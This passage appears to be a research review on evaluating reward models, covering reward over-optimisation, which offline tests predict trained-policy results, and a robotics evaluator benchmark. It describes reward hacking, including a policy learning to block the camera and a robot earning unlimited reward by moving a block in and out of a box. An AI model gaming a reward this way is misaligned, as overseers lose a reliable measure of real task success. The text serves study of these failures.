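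They also found weak evidence that test results predict robustness. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to produce similar gold scores under best-of-1,000, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. Like the RoboReward checkpoints, these models shared an architecture and a source of labels. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping in that it didn't improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

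Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of training data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K the largest KL divergence allowed. The average gain in true reward is then at most

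σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so in this model a KL budget above 7.6 can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to 9.9 but increases the largest possible gain by only 14%. Curves of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Designers therefore have a reason to set the KL budget according to the amount of data, but the mathematical model assumes that answers are unrelated to each other, so it doesn't cover an exploit that works on every prompt.

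### Which offline tests predict the policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising a policy against it. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each as the true reward for the other nine. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the learned reward and calculated its improvement in true reward as a share of the improvement from optimising the true reward directly. Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. The models differed because of random label flips, so the correlations could be lower for models with different systematic errors.

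Among strong reward models, test accuracy can fail to predict how well the trained policy performs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists a group of eight reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. After reinforcement learning, the policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The correlation across the eight is about −0.2. The policies' scores are so close that chance may have determined their order, but a team that chose a reward model by benchmark score would have gained nothing.

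One possible remedy is to test the reward model on the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other models' answers may be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. But when Wen and colleagues built tests from the initial policy's answers, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning, and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive tests compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because the policy soon stops producing bad answers during training.

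Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs on 14 existing reward models for mathematics. They fitted one curve to the true reward under best-of-n and another to the learned reward, then divided the area between the curves by the area under the true one. A large ratio means that the gains in learned reward from optimisation differ greatly from the gains in true reward. The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each test explained for two policies.

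| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 82% | 60% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 21% | 7% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from random models | 92% | 74% |
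| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 94% | 80% |

The first test was almost useless because a reward model could score well by judging length or style instead of correctness. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. Rewriting the human solutions removed much of this difference.

Comparing the correct answer with several wrong ones makes the test more like optimisation, where the policy has to find only one wrong answer with a high enough score. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer first in 95% of comparisons with a single wrong answer. If the comparisons were independent, the correct answer would beat nine wrong answers 63% of the time, and 63 wrong answers only 4% of the time. The wrong answers also have to differ from each other, because three versions of the same mistake mostly test the same weakness.

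The test design that best predicted over-optimisation wasn't always the best predictor of the final policy's results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in over-optimisation but only 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in those results. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing tests solely to match their measure of over-optimisation. Their results come only from mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

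When a reward model explains its verdicts, grading the explanations too may help predict how well the trained policy performs. *R-Align* (2026) reports that verdict accuracy alone predicted policy performance only weakly, while a score that also required a sound explanation had a 0.947 correlation with policy performance on one benchmark. A reward model that reaches correct verdicts for the wrong reasons may get them wrong when the policy's answers change.

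### Ranking attempts and tracking progress

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* includes RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark released in November 2026 that separates two abilities that a single accuracy figure combines. It contains 1,117 videos of robots carrying out 52 tasks under learned policies. Its labels record which task requirements are met at each moment and whether the camera view shows enough to judge them. The paper reports tests of 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general vision-language models.

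The best evaluators ranked finished attempts well. For three of them, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of the tasks where attempts differed, compared with less than half for a random choice. Complete successes were about twice as common as usual in the top-scoring 10% of attempts for Robometer, RoboReward and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The evaluators were much worse at detecting lost progress, such as when a robot drops an object. In the table, the ranking column gives Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect ranking of finished attempts. The other columns give the share of real losses that each evaluator detected and the share of its reported losses that were real.

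| Evaluator | Ranking of attempts | Losses detected | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the whole video | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |

RoboReward detected the fewest losses of any specialised evaluator, yet it was among the best at identifying complete successes. Showing GPT-6.1 Sol only two frames at a time raised the share of losses it detected to 36%, but two thirds of the losses it reported were then false. In one video, a robot putting books on a shelf knocked the shelf over. Of the nine evaluators examined on that video, only five lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before.

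A common test checks whether a score rises over a successful video. A clock, which tracks only elapsed time, scored perfectly on this test, better than every evaluator, but it detected no losses and couldn't rank finished attempts.

None of the evaluators could signal that the camera view was insufficient, and most became less accurate when the view hid the important evidence. Most evaluators that compared two frames still indicated progress when no view showed the task. A policy could exploit this by learning to block the camera.

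### Why selection needs less accuracy than training

Selecting the best of several attempts only requires ranking them correctly. An evaluator can score them all too high, or miss every setback within them, and still choose the best one. The attempts are also finished before the evaluator scores them, so its errors can't influence them.

Best-of-n selection can make an attempt at most n times as likely as it was originally, because an attempt can win only if it is among the n candidates. If the average error on the policy's attempts is 0.02, the average error on the best of four is at most 0.08. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit and can make a rare false positive thousands of times as common. Selection loses its advantage when n is very large, as Gao and colleagues' curves show, or when a policy repeatedly learns to copy the selected attempts. After five rounds of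 perfectly copying the best of four, an attempt could be up to 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely as at the start.

Training on progress scores also relies on the judgements that the benchmark's evaluators make least accurately. Suppose a reward model compares each pair of successive states, and gives +1 when the robot puts a block in a box but 0 instead of −1 when it takes the block out. A policy can then earn unlimited reward by moving the same block in and out. The same error would do no harm when choosing which of ten finished attempts to keep, if the model correctly recognises a full box at the end of an attempt.
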